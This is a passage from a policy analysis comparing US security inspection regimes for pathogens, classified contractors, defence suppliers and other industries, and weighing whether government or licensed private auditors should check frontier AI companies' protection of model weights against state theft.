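A laboratory that wants to work with anthrax, Ebola or certain toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run together. The laboratory lists its microbes, rooms, staff and planned work, and inspectors visit before it gets a certificate. It needs approval for many later changes, and the programme approved 960 of these in 2024. Moving a sample to another laboratory also needs permission, as do a few especially risky experiments. Registration can be slow. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, including two from 2019.

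Everyone with access to regulated pathogens in the US must first pass an FBI check and repeat it every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI rejected 18 people that year, mostly for their immigration status, a criminal conviction or drug use. Four appealed and lost. The check searches electronic records, so it can find a known criminal but is much less likely to find someone whom a foreign intelligence service has just recruited. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist with legitimate access at an Army laboratory, although a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove this.

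The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections of its 230 registered organisations in 2024, some without notice. In 2025 final reports took 19 working days on average, and staff sent both of that year's urgent warnings within eight. They missed their 30-day target for 12 per cent of reports, nearly always because of the same funding lapse that interrupted the nuclear inspections.

Laboratories reported nine losses, 273 accidental releases and no thefts in 2024. The releases included needle injuries and spills. Most happened at clinics and other laboratories outside the programme, where staff had not known what they were handling. Staff offered medical care to 945 people, and nobody fell ill. The missing material was found in one of the nine losses, and the laboratories traced the other eight to poor records, such as when someone used up a sample without recording it.

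The absence of known thefts is only partly reassuring, because an inventory check would not detect a scientist who took a tiny amount of a microbe, grew more elsewhere and left the original in the freezer.

Paperwork also failed to reveal the best-known lapse of the past 15 years. In 2015 it emerged that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for about a decade sometimes sent other laboratories live anthrax in samples that were supposed to be dead. Dugway was a registered laboratory. An inspector could have seen from its records that staff had treated the samples to kill the spores, but only testing the samples would have shown that the treatment did not always work.

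Severe penalties are rare. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024, and it referred one organisation to investigators over its inventory and records. It usually agrees a plan with the laboratory to fix the problems. One laboratory that started such a plan in 2020 was still being monitored in 2024. A suspended laboratory must stop all work with the microbes but may keep them in secure storage, according to *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, an archived guide to the programme's penalties. Regulators can therefore halt dangerous work without first having the samples moved.

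### Cleared contractors

Private companies that handle classified information belong to the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993. A company first needs a facility clearance, a government decision that it is eligible for classified work. It must then set up a security programme, watch for insider threats and report certain events, such as employees' foreign travel. If foreigners own or influence the company, it may also have to agree to special controls. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews each facility, rates its security, sets deadlines for fixing problems and can withdraw the clearance. People who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison.

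This regime, like AI companies, has to protect information that a spy can copy while leaving the original in place. It also provides the clearest evidence of what happens when inspectors have too much to do. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had about 480 staff to oversee more than 12,500 facilities, or roughly one for every 26. Defence department guidance calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal year 2023, DCSA was responsible for reviewing 9,611 facilities and completed 3,618 reviews, or 38 per cent. It completed 4,634 in 2025, and at that rate it would need 2.7 years to visit every facility once.

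The shortage dates back to at least fiscal year 2016, when DCSA's predecessor failed to review about 60 per cent of cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information*. In 2023 DCSA told the Pentagon that it had resources for only 25 to 30 per cent of the oversight it was supposed to carry out. Its preferred solution was to add 436 field staff, which would have more than doubled the number it had. By September 2025 Pentagon officials had adopted none of its proposals, and said that DCSA had not tied them closely enough to official requirements.

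DCSA officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that a review is late. GAO repeats this figure without publishing the data behind it, and DCSA has a reason to make delays look harmful because it wants more staff. It is still plausible that weaknesses increase when reviews are late, since ten of GAO's 12 focus groups of field staff also said that long gaps between reviews increase risk.

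Most of the weaknesses are mundane. At the end of fiscal year 2025 the agency had 1,032 open weaknesses, and the largest groups involved written procedures and staff training. Computer security made up only 11 per cent. Contractors report most security violations, typically when someone puts classified information on an unclassified computer by mistake. Self-reporting helps to clean up accidents, but an employee who steals documents is unlikely to report it.

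DCSA has tried to save time by moving about 5,000 facilities that hold no classified material on site to a central office, which relies heavily on remote reviews. Participants in all 12 focus groups said the office had too few staff. Remote reviews make sense for sites with little to steal, but they would be a poor substitute for visiting a company that keeps its most valuable assets on its own servers.

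### Defence suppliers

Many Pentagon suppliers hold information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical details of military equipment. The Pentagon wrote cybersecurity requirements into their contracts but at first let them assess their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of suppliers and found that they did not consistently follow the rules. Some lacked multifactor authentication or had not fixed known software flaws. Mitch and colleagues describe a similar pattern in health care, where regulators relied on self-assessments until proactive audits revealed widespread failures.

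The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was supposed to replace many self-assessments with independent ones. The first phase began in November 2025. Companies at the lowest level assess themselves every year and formally affirm that they take basic precautions (Heckmann, 2026, *Consultants Warn of Overconfidence as CMMC Phase 2 Deadline Looms*). Independent assessments were due to become compulsory for many other suppliers on 10 November 2026.

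Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*, reported that in July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its certification programme, CMMC, kept only the self-assessments, and began a 60-day review. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, notes that the review focused on costs and complexity for smaller firms, and that suppliers still have to meet the underlying security requirements. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems.

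One problem was that the programme had only around 100 assessors in May. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought it needed thousands to bring down fees and waiting times. A small firm with good security could therefore have lost a contract because it could not find an assessor.

The suspension leaves the Pentagon relying on the kind of evidence it had already found to be poor. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys from August in which suppliers' confidence had grown faster than their ability to show that they complied. The firms behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services, so they benefit if suppliers look unprepared. The inspector general's audit is better evidence because it checked suppliers' claims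 against their systems.

### Six other regimes

The chemical plant regime let each site design its own protection, and federal inspectors helped sites develop their plans. However, a 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants said the guidance no longer applied to them. The law behind the regime expired in 2023, so the department can no longer enforce the standards.

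The electricity industry began with voluntary standards after a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people. Some companies did not follow them, and the industry body that wrote them asked for legal powers. It got these powers in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. The standards are now compulsory, but in 2019 government auditors found that they left out some recommended cybersecurity practices. Rules that an industry writes for itself can therefore be weak even when a regulator enforces them.

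Cloud companies need FedRAMP approval before federal agencies can use their services. FedRAMP sorts services into low, moderate and high impact, with stricter requirements where a breach would do more harm. The programme struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies used services it had not approved. A slow approval process can reduce security if people work around it.

The health department oversees more than a million health care organisations. Its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. The department cannot visit every organisation, so it relies on random audits, complaints and reports of breaches. It also publishes a list of breaches that affect more than 500 people, which critics call the "wall of shame". Such a list can make hospitals more careful because they want patients to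 trust them, but it works only after someone has noticed a breach.

Banks and card companies set their own rules for payment cards, and use automated scans to look for weaknesses in shops' computer systems. Mitch and colleagues cite researchers who tested the scanners and found that some missed known flaws, so shops with serious weaknesses sometimes got certificates. Automated checks are cheap enough to run often, but a regulator also has to test the scanners.

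Federal bank regulators keep teams of examiners inside the largest US banks. The examiners can read confidential records, question managers and follow a problem for months. They mostly assess whether the bank takes unwise risks, and security is one part of their work. Constant access does not guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank was smaller than the banks with the largest resident teams, but it had its own group of federal supervisors when it failed in 2023. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

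### What carries over to AI companies

Nuclear fuel plants can measure their uranium, so a shortfall may reveal a theft. This check does not work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Pathogens and classified documents have the same problem, and their security regimes rely mainly on controlling who has access. AI companies have an advantage because their servers can record each time someone reads the weights, which can expose copying if the thief cannot alter the logs. Inspectors should therefore spend less time counting copies and more time testing logs and limits on outgoing data. Logs help less with algorithmic secrets, for which the closest parallel is a classified programme that vets staff and shares information only with those who need it.

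There are few frontier AI companies, so inspectors would avoid the problem that has done the most damage elsewhere, which is having too many organisations to inspect. DCSA has thousands of facilities to visit, and the health department has more than a million organisations to cover. If inspectors spent 5,000 hours a year on each of ten AI companies, which is in the range of what the NRC spends on a reactor, the total would be 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time inspectors at 1,700 hours each. These inspectors would be expensive, and they would also have to visit cloud providers and data centres, but a government could afford them far more easily than it could afford to inspect every defence supplier.

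The small number of AI companies also makes oversight harder. The NRC can tell when a nuclear plant is unusually bad because dozens of others face similar risks. With five or ten AI companies, each with its own systems, an inspector has much less to compare. Regulators may also hesitate to shut down a company that supplies the government and much of the economy. The intermediate penalty for pathogen laboratories looks useful here because it would be easier to impose than a complete shutdown. An authority could order a company to stop certain work with a model and keep its weights locked away until the company repaired a fault.

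The lack of a settled standard is a more serious obstacle. Prescriptive rules work well for payment cards because shops handle the same kind of data in similar ways. AI companies' systems differ and change quickly, and experts still disagree about what would stop an attack by a leading state. Any detailed list of controls would soon be out of date, as the chemical guidance was. Mock attacks avoid part of this problem, because an inspector can describe the attacker and try to steal a harmless file that stands in for the weights without first deciding which controls are best. RAND's classes of attacker could be the starting point for a design basis threat.

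But the nuclear version would need changes. Reactor operators do not have to defend against foreign governments, which are the main worry for AI companies, so the testers would need a state's skills and tools, as in Nevo's proposal for quarterly test attacks by the government. Nuclear guards also defend a fixed site for a few hours, while a spy agency may spend a year inside a company's network or recruit an employee. A realistic test would have to run for months and include suppliers and staff.

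A visit every three years would be far too infrequent, because a company could train several new models and replace much of its software between visits. Even DCSA's target of 12 to 18 months looks slow for a company whose most valuable asset may be only a few months old. Resident inspectors fit this pace better. They could see when a team opens a new server or gives a model wider access, and call in specialists when needed. METR's team at Anthropic already has a similar position, but for a different purpose and with the company's permission. Rotating resident inspectors would be sensible, though seven years is a long time in AI. The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that they also need the power to make a company act, and managers who are willing to use it.

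The nuclear regime also offers a reasonable way to publish results. The NRC says whether a plant has a security finding of more than very low significance but keeps the details secret. An AI inspector could do the same, for example by reporting that a company had one serious weakness and repaired it within 30 days. This would inform customers and legislators without giving attackers details they could exploit.

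These regimes are weakest where they depend on continued political support. Since 2023, the chemical programme has lapsed, the Pentagon has suspended compulsory outside assessments, and the NRC has decided to hand the job of running mock attacks to the plants. Each change had its own causes, and lower costs do help, particularly for small suppliers. But the Pentagon and NRC decisions replaced outside checks with self-checks, despite good evidence from defence and health care that self-checks overstate compliance. Years without a known disaster make inspections look unnecessary. The pressure to cut inspections could be even stronger for AI companies, because a successful theft of weights might never become public.

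## Whether government should do the auditing

A government agency, a private firm or an industry body could each audit frontier AI companies. The argument for giving the job to government has five premises:

1. The theft of a frontier model would harm many people besides the company that made it.
2. Companies therefore spend too little on security, and competition makes this worse.
3. Companies cannot judge or stop an attack by a leading state on their own.
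4. Government has intelligence, attack teams and legal powers that private auditors lack.
5. Inspections make companies more secure, rather than just producing paperwork.

The fifth premise has the least evidence behind it, and the other four matter much less if it is false.

### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose, using invented figures, that a security measure costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the measure saves it an average of $50 million a year, which is less than the measure costs, so the company has no commercial reason to buy it. If the theft would also cost other people $4 billion, the measure saves an average of $250 million a year in total, which is more than it costs. Mitch and colleagues found that this mismatch between a company's losses and total losses underlies the rules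 for nuclear and chemical plants, and think it could apply to AI.

The main argument against government intervention is that AI companies already want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, have plenty of money and experts, and in several cases have promised to strengthen their security as their models become more capable. This argument holds for some thefts, such as one where a rival sells a copy of the model, because they would hurt the company directly. But if a foreign intelligence service secretly used a stolen model to break into power companies, the company that made the model might not lose any customers.

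Nobody knows how much a security lapse at an AI company would harm outsiders. Mitch and colleagues point out that in AI, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power, there is little precedent for a private company's security lapse doing serious damage to society. The harm also depends on the model. If Chinese companies would match a model within about six months anyway, stealing it gains China only that much time. That might matter little for a model that writes good marketing copy, but a lot for one that finds software flaws far better than anything attackers can otherwise get. Government audits are therefore easier to justify for companies that hold the second kind of model.

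### Competition and delay

Security measures often slow research, and delay is expensive. Dean Ball, who contributed to the White House's AI Action Plan, explains in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that a company recovers much of what it spent on training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. A company that accepts a delay for security loses some of those months to its rivals. Mitch and colleagues add that companies may invest less in security if they expect their rivals to do the same, and that former employees have described a lax approach to security. A rule that delays all competitors equally removes the disadvantage of accepting a delay for security.

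But a US rule would not delay Chinese companies. Suppose strict security would slow US companies by one month, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. If only the lead matters, strict security is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a theft by more than about 17 percentage points. A cut from 40 to 10 per cent would be enough, but a cut from 20 to 10 per cent would not. This calculation understates the value of security because it leaves out the other harms of a theft. Still, inspectors have good reason to insist first on measures that hardly slow anyone down, such as closing the accounts of former staff, and to ask for better evidence before demanding the more disruptive measures at SL4.

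### Help from government without audits

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, states the third premise, that companies lack the tools, authorities and resources to counter a state by themselves. A company can look for intruders on its own servers, but an intelligence agency might learn months earlier that a foreign service has assigned a team to break in. AI companies hire former intelligence officers who know how such services work, but these officers generally lose access to current intelligence when they leave government.

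This premise supports government help more directly than it supports government audits. The Cipher Brief article recommends classified briefings, voluntary guidelines like those for biological laboratories, and a lead agency that would offer AI companies security services. All of this would be cheaper than an inspectorate, would be less likely to provoke resistance, and could start without a new law.

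The weakness of only offering companies help is that nobody checks what they do with it. An agency might warn a company that foreign spies are exploiting a certain brand of router, and the company might put off replacing its routers until after the next product launch. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must not leave the security of these companies to private business decisions. Whether they are right depends mostly on whether competition makes companies put off repairs. If it does, warnings alone will not be enough.

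### Official powers and official leaks

Government has the clearest advantage in attack tests. Teams from the NSA and from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, already test defence contractors for free, according to Mitch and colleagues. They can imitate foreign attackers whose methods a commercial tester may never have seen. A law could also let government inspectors demand any log, question staff without their managers present and order a company to stop work on a model. A private auditor sees only what the contract allows, and a company that dislikes the auditor can hire another.

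The advantage in intelligence is harder to use. In a discussion of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the government lacks usable arrangements for clearing people and sharing classified data with model evaluators. Khan thinks this problem may be much harder than gathering the intelligence. Security inspectors would face it too. An inspector who knows from a secret source that a router is unsafe may be unable to tell the engineers why they should replace it. The inspector could order the change without explaining it, but the engineers would have to trust an order they cannot check, and they might miss the same flaw elsewhere.

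Government agencies also get hacked. Lohn cites the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the US government, and the Cipher Brief article lists the State Department among the victims of recent Chinese operations. An AI company's audit file would be an attractive target because it might identify the engineers who can copy the model weights and the alarms that nobody answers at night. If one agency stored the files of ten companies, a single break-in could expose them all.

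The risk of theft is a serious objection to keeping detailed audit files in one place, but a weaker objection to government audits in general, because attackers have also targeted private evaluators such as METR. Inspectors could work on the company's own machines, leave the detailed evidence there and take away only a short summary. They also don't need a copy of the weights, because they can test the defences with a harmless file of the same size. Some risk would remain, because each inspector is one more person with inside knowledge whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

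### Security or paperwork

Critics of inspection say that companies learn to do only what satisfies the inspector. Mitch and colleagues call this a "checklist mentality" and consider it a danger of both government-led regimes they propose for AI. A company's engineers know where its weak points are, but may not disclose them if they are not on the official list. An industry body might do better, because its members would help write the rules and would know which measures give the most protection for the money.

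The record of other industries mostly shows whether companies follow rules, so it does not settle whether government should do the auditing. It is therefore reasonable to expect inspectors to find faults at AI companies, but less certain that fixing those faults would stop an attack by a state.

The type of inspection probably matters more than who carries it out. A review of written policies can generate a lot of paperwork without improving security, while an attack test is harder to pass with documents alone. If government testers need nine days to copy a decoy file in March and cannot copy it in 40 days in September, the company has very likely become harder to steal from, at least for that team. The fifth premise is plausible for a regime built on such tests and repair deadlines, but much weaker for one built on paperwork.

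### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to organise oversight of AI companies' security. The strictest, which they call government-enforced standards, would need a new law and a regulator in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which now evaluates AI models and works on standards. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Each company registers its models and reports how much computing power it used to train them.
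2. The regulator assigns the company to one of three tiers. The top tier covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.
3. Companies in the upper two tiers submit a security plan, which the regulator reviews.
4. Inspectors visit and compare the plan with what staff actually do. At top-tier companies, government teams also try to break in.
5. Companies report serious incidents within 72 hours and send in a broader summary every quarter.
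6. A company that fails gets a repair plan, with perhaps 30 days for critical faults and 90 for moderate ones. If it misses the deadlines, the regulator can fine it, publish its failure or halt its training runs.

A second model, authorisation for federal use, would apply only to companies that want government customers. It would extend FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, and could start without a new law. An accredited private assessor would test the company, and a federal office would then grant an authorisation that might last two years. AI models that handle more sensitive data would need stronger protection.

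Under industry certification, the companies would set up a consortium that writes standards, accredits auditors and keeps a public register of who has passed. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's findings. Under voluntary collaboration, the loosest model, government would help companies with threat information, attack tests and staff vetting, but no one would enforce a common standard.

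| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High | A theft could be catastrophic for outsiders |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | The main aim is to protect the government's own use of AI |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Companies want shared rules and would publish each other's failures |
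| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low | The risks are modest, or companies already have enough reason to protect themselves |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on other industries and on 17 interviews, relatively few of them with people then working at AI companies. The ratings are sensible as a rough ranking. The certification schemes run by card companies and electricity firms show why industry certification scores poorly. Even these schemes depended on powers that government had authorised, and AI companies do not have such powers.

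Mitch and colleagues say that government-enforced standards set the highest bar, but those standards are set at roughly SL3 and SL4. Their scheme for federal use requires the equivalent of SL5 when an AI model handles secret data. Government-enforced standards get the top rating mainly because they cover every company with a high-risk model. A regulator that wanted to stop the most determined state attacks would have to set stricter standards.

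The tiers could also go out of date quickly. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a model that needs 10^26 calculations today will need about 3.5 × 10^25 a year from now. Its maker would then fall into the middle tier, which has yearly audits but no government attack tests, even though the model would be just as dangerous to lose. For reasons like this, Ball wants government to regulate companies as a whole instead of individual models. That approach suits security audits because the same doors and passwords may protect all of a company's models.

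The fines look small for large companies. For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest a penalty that starts at $10 million and grows by, for instance, $5 million a day, capped at perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, the cap would be $600 million, and the fine would take 118 days to reach it. Such a company might rather pay the fine than delay an important model, so the power to halt training is a much stronger threat.

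Federal authorisation would be the fastest way to impose binding requirements, but it would have to cover the systems where companies develop their models. Federal agencies can already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services, without the companies having to apply all the same controls to their development systems, which a thief would presumably target. Even if authorisation covered those systems, it would not reach any company willing to give up government customers.

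### Private auditors with a government licence

Ball proposes a middle course in which government licenses private auditors, much as it licenses accountants. Different firms could specialise in different risks. Government could make certification compulsory, or it could reward certified companies with contracts or some protection from lawsuits. Companies might seek even a voluntary certificate, because insurers and large corporate customers would be wary of a company without one.

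Ball's main argument is that good auditors of AI companies need rare skills, and private firms can pay far more for them than the civil service can. Private firms can also buy computing power quickly and try out new methods, such as continuous audits carried out partly by AI. Ball also thinks that European regulators would trust a private body more than an arm of the US government, which could spare companies some duplicate inspections. He discloses that he was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, so he had a stake in the outcome, but his arguments can be judged on their merits.

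The objections to government auditing are stronger for model safety than for security. Government struggles to hire people who understand how frontier models behave, but it already employs some of the world's best hackers. Ball himself makes an exception for threats "where the most relevant knowledge resides principally within the government", and gives foreign attempts to hack AI companies as an example. However, he wants security agencies to test and advise rather than regulate.

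Khan questions whether a private system would be quicker to build, since nobody has yet set up the network of certified assessors it needs. Khan thinks government assessors, with only about five leading companies to cover, could be faster and more independent. The Pentagon's programme for assessing its suppliers has had a shortage of assessors, which supports Khan's doubt about the speed of a private system, although that programme had to cover far more companies.

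A mix of private and government auditing is probably best for security. Licensed firms could do the routine work, such as checking permissions and software updates. The government could specify which attackers companies must be able to stop, run the attack tests, and recheck some of the firms' results. To prevent companies from choosing the most lenient auditor, the government could assign auditors or make companies change them every few years.

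### Where companies and critics stand

The companies support outside checks in general, but their proposals differ on how much power government should have. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also strengthen CAISI, which would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. According to Khan, Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, proposes a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which government could stop or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Ball writes that Google has also signalled support for the broad idea of independent verification.

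These proposals are mostly about how models behave, and a company that favours them may still not want federal inspectors in its server rooms. OpenAI comes closer to supporting security rules in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), which calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Such a requirement would be binding, but would not by itself determine who inspects the companies.

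The Trump administration has so far preferred private auditors and voluntary promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The promises are not legally binding and set no deadline for completing the audits. They could help build up the auditing profession, but they concern model safety, so the audits would not necessarily show whether a spy could copy a model's weights.

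In a letter of 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in urging the Senate to let government, not the companies, set binding standards, and in asking for mandatory, independent audits of AI models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, to test whether safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department.

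### Money and inspectors

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, gives the most detailed public estimate of what a stronger agency would cost. It estimates that an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI's budget in mid-2025 was $10 million a year. The higher annual running cost is less than the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra.

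However, the enlarged body would spend most of this money on testing what models can do, warning the president about emergencies and funding research, rather than on security audits. It would also need a computer cluster at SL5, because some of its tests require a copy of the weights, and holding a copy creates a new risk of theft, according to the memo. A security inspectorate could do without the cluster but would need people who know how to attack buildings and networks.

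Government audits of ten companies would cost roughly $40 million a year. A nuclear level of inspection would require about 30 full-time inspectors. Four attack tests a year at each company, with ten people spending six weeks on each test, would take 2,400 weeks of work, or another 50 full-time staff. The estimate assumes that each of these 80 people would cost $500,000 a year, including support. The $500,000 and six-week figures are guesses, but the total would have to be several times larger before cost became a good reason to reject the idea.

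Tests of this size would be much weaker than a real state attack. Ten people working for six weeks do a little over one person-year of work, whereas RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state as 100 specialists working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. Imitating such an operation at full scale once a year at each of ten companies could cost another $100 million. Finding the people would be harder than finding the money, because the ten tests would need 1,000 specialists. An agency would do better to run one or two full-scale tests a year and use smaller ones elsewhere.

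Recent events at CAISI show that funding alone does not make an agency capable. Ball writes that the government hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run it, and that senior officials fired that person within days. Other CAISI staff were reportedly ordered to stop work for much of a period in 2026 when officials were worried about new models' capabilities. Skilled people will be reluctant to leave well-paid jobs for an agency like that. An inspectorate would need special pay rules for its staff and protection from sudden dismissals. It could also borrow specialists from the NSA and the national laboratories.

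### Smaller companies

Many compliance costs do not shrink with the size of the company. If meeting the standard costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, especially those with fewer than 50 employees, already find the security rules for defence work a barrier to entering the market. Khan warns that audits could act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier. Large companies might welcome this, which is a reason to be a little suspicious when they ask for regulation.

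Exempting small companies from audits would be a mistake, because spies care about the value of a model, not the size of the company that made it. A startup with 60 employees and a frontier model may be the easiest place to steal one. It would be better to exempt companies whose models are well behind the frontier, and to give small frontier companies free attack tests and help with staff vetting. The public would pay for part of their security, which seems fair because the public would bear much of the harm from a theft.

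### Inspections as political leverage

Government audits would also give officials a new way to pressure companies. An administration that wanted a company to loosen its limits on military use, for example, could threaten it with a bad report or a long inspection. Inspectors would see internal messages, unreleased products and perhaps records of the company's disputes with the government.

Recent events give the worry some basis. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of the country's most capable AI models to become unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. Ball thought the underlying security concerns were legitimate but complained that officials did not seem to know what a company had to do to win approval. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto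 AI* that, as of October, the administration had still not published its framework for vetting models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

These cases also weaken the objection, because the government pressured companies in this way without any audit law. Audits under a published standard, with written findings and a right of appeal, could make arbitrary decisions harder to defend. Secret or vague rules would make such decisions easier to defend, since a company could not show that it had met the rules.

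The main proposals contain some safeguards. The November framework would restrict examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. Mitch and colleagues would give major enforcement decisions to a five-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board would offer little protection if a president could dismiss its members at will. A law could also bar inspectors from sharing what they learn with officials who award contracts or approve releases, and allow courts to review any order to stop work.

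Licensing private auditors would give officials less direct access to companies' files, but an administration could still threaten to withdraw an auditor's licence. Fixed licence terms would make that threat harder to carry out. So would licensing several auditors, because a company could still get certified if one of them lost its licence.

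## What current laws and proposals allow inspectors to do

Federal inspectors currently have no clear legal right to find out who can copy the model weights at companies like OpenAI or Anthropic. The main exception is that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can review any part of a company that holds classified government information. But that agency protects government secrets, which normally don't include a company's own weights. Laws and proposals written for AI mostly deal with what models can do or how they behave. Some also mention theft, but most of these leave security checks to the company or someone it hires.

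### Security as a condition of Pentagon contracts

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the closest federal law to a security rule for AI companies. It is part of the annual act that authorises defence spending, and it took effect on 18 December 2025. It requires the defence secretary to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then to change the procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. The framework must address theft, tampering, poisoned data and counterfeit parts. It covers weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms" used in development, which includes algorithmic secrets.

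Section 1513 requires protection in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy, rather than using RAND's scale. The most capable systems have priority. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's term for computers it uses for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified information. Some of those computers are much better guarded than others, so the strictest requirements could end up close to SL5 or well below it. The secretary must also consider how much the requirements would slow AI development, and tailor each one narrowly to the work a contractor does. Officials could use this text to support either weak or strict rules.

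Section 1513 doesn't give anyone the right to enter a contractor's premises. It requires the Pentagon to build as far as it can on existing frameworks, including CMMC, the certification programme for defence suppliers. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's compulsory outside assessments in July 2026, so if AI requirements were applied the same way now, companies would start by assessing themselves. Section 1513 doesn't set any fines. A contractor that failed to meet the requirements would presumably risk losing its contract, and one that lied about its compliance could face a fraud suit.

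The framework also has no deadline. The only fixed date is for a progress update to the congressional defence committees, which was due on 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment. Contractors have nothing new to comply with until the Pentagon writes the framework and puts it into their contracts.

Even then, the rules will apply only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic could therefore fall outside the rules for a reason unrelated to how much a spy would want its weights. Unreleased models are another gap. If the Pentagon has not acquired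 a model, its weights are probably not covered, although the methods behind it may be if the company also used them for a model the Pentagon has acquired.

A Senate bill from October 2026 would give the Pentagon more information about its largest AI contractors. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Within 180 days of enactment, the defence secretary would have to issue rules under which these companies:

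- describe their security measures and who has access to model weights and training;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious weaknesses in a model, or worrying behaviour by it, within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

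Of the bills now before Congress, this one deals most directly with how companies guard their models. It would require an executive to attest four times a year that the access list is accurate, which is a good reason to have someone check the list. But the bill relies on self-attestation, and the security guidance accompanying the reports would be voluntary. The 72-hour reporting period also starts when the company discovers a theft, so companies with poor monitoring would have less to report. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for decades, so the fiscal 2027 act is an obvious place to attach a bill like this.

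Other parts of the 2026 act would help inspectors without giving them any authority over companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a provision requiring the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Another sets up a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements. A third bars the defence secretary from closing certain teams that test the Pentagon's cyber defences, unless the secretary first certifies to Congress that the law's conditions have been met. Such teams could help test AI companies if a law ever allowed it.

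A 2015 law set up a voluntary process for companies and federal agencies to share information about cyber threats, but the law expired on 30 January 2026. In April, Congress was still considering whether to renew it. The lapse matters for AI companies because warnings about foreign hackers are among the cheapest help the government can offer them.

### Voluntary tests and a signed accord

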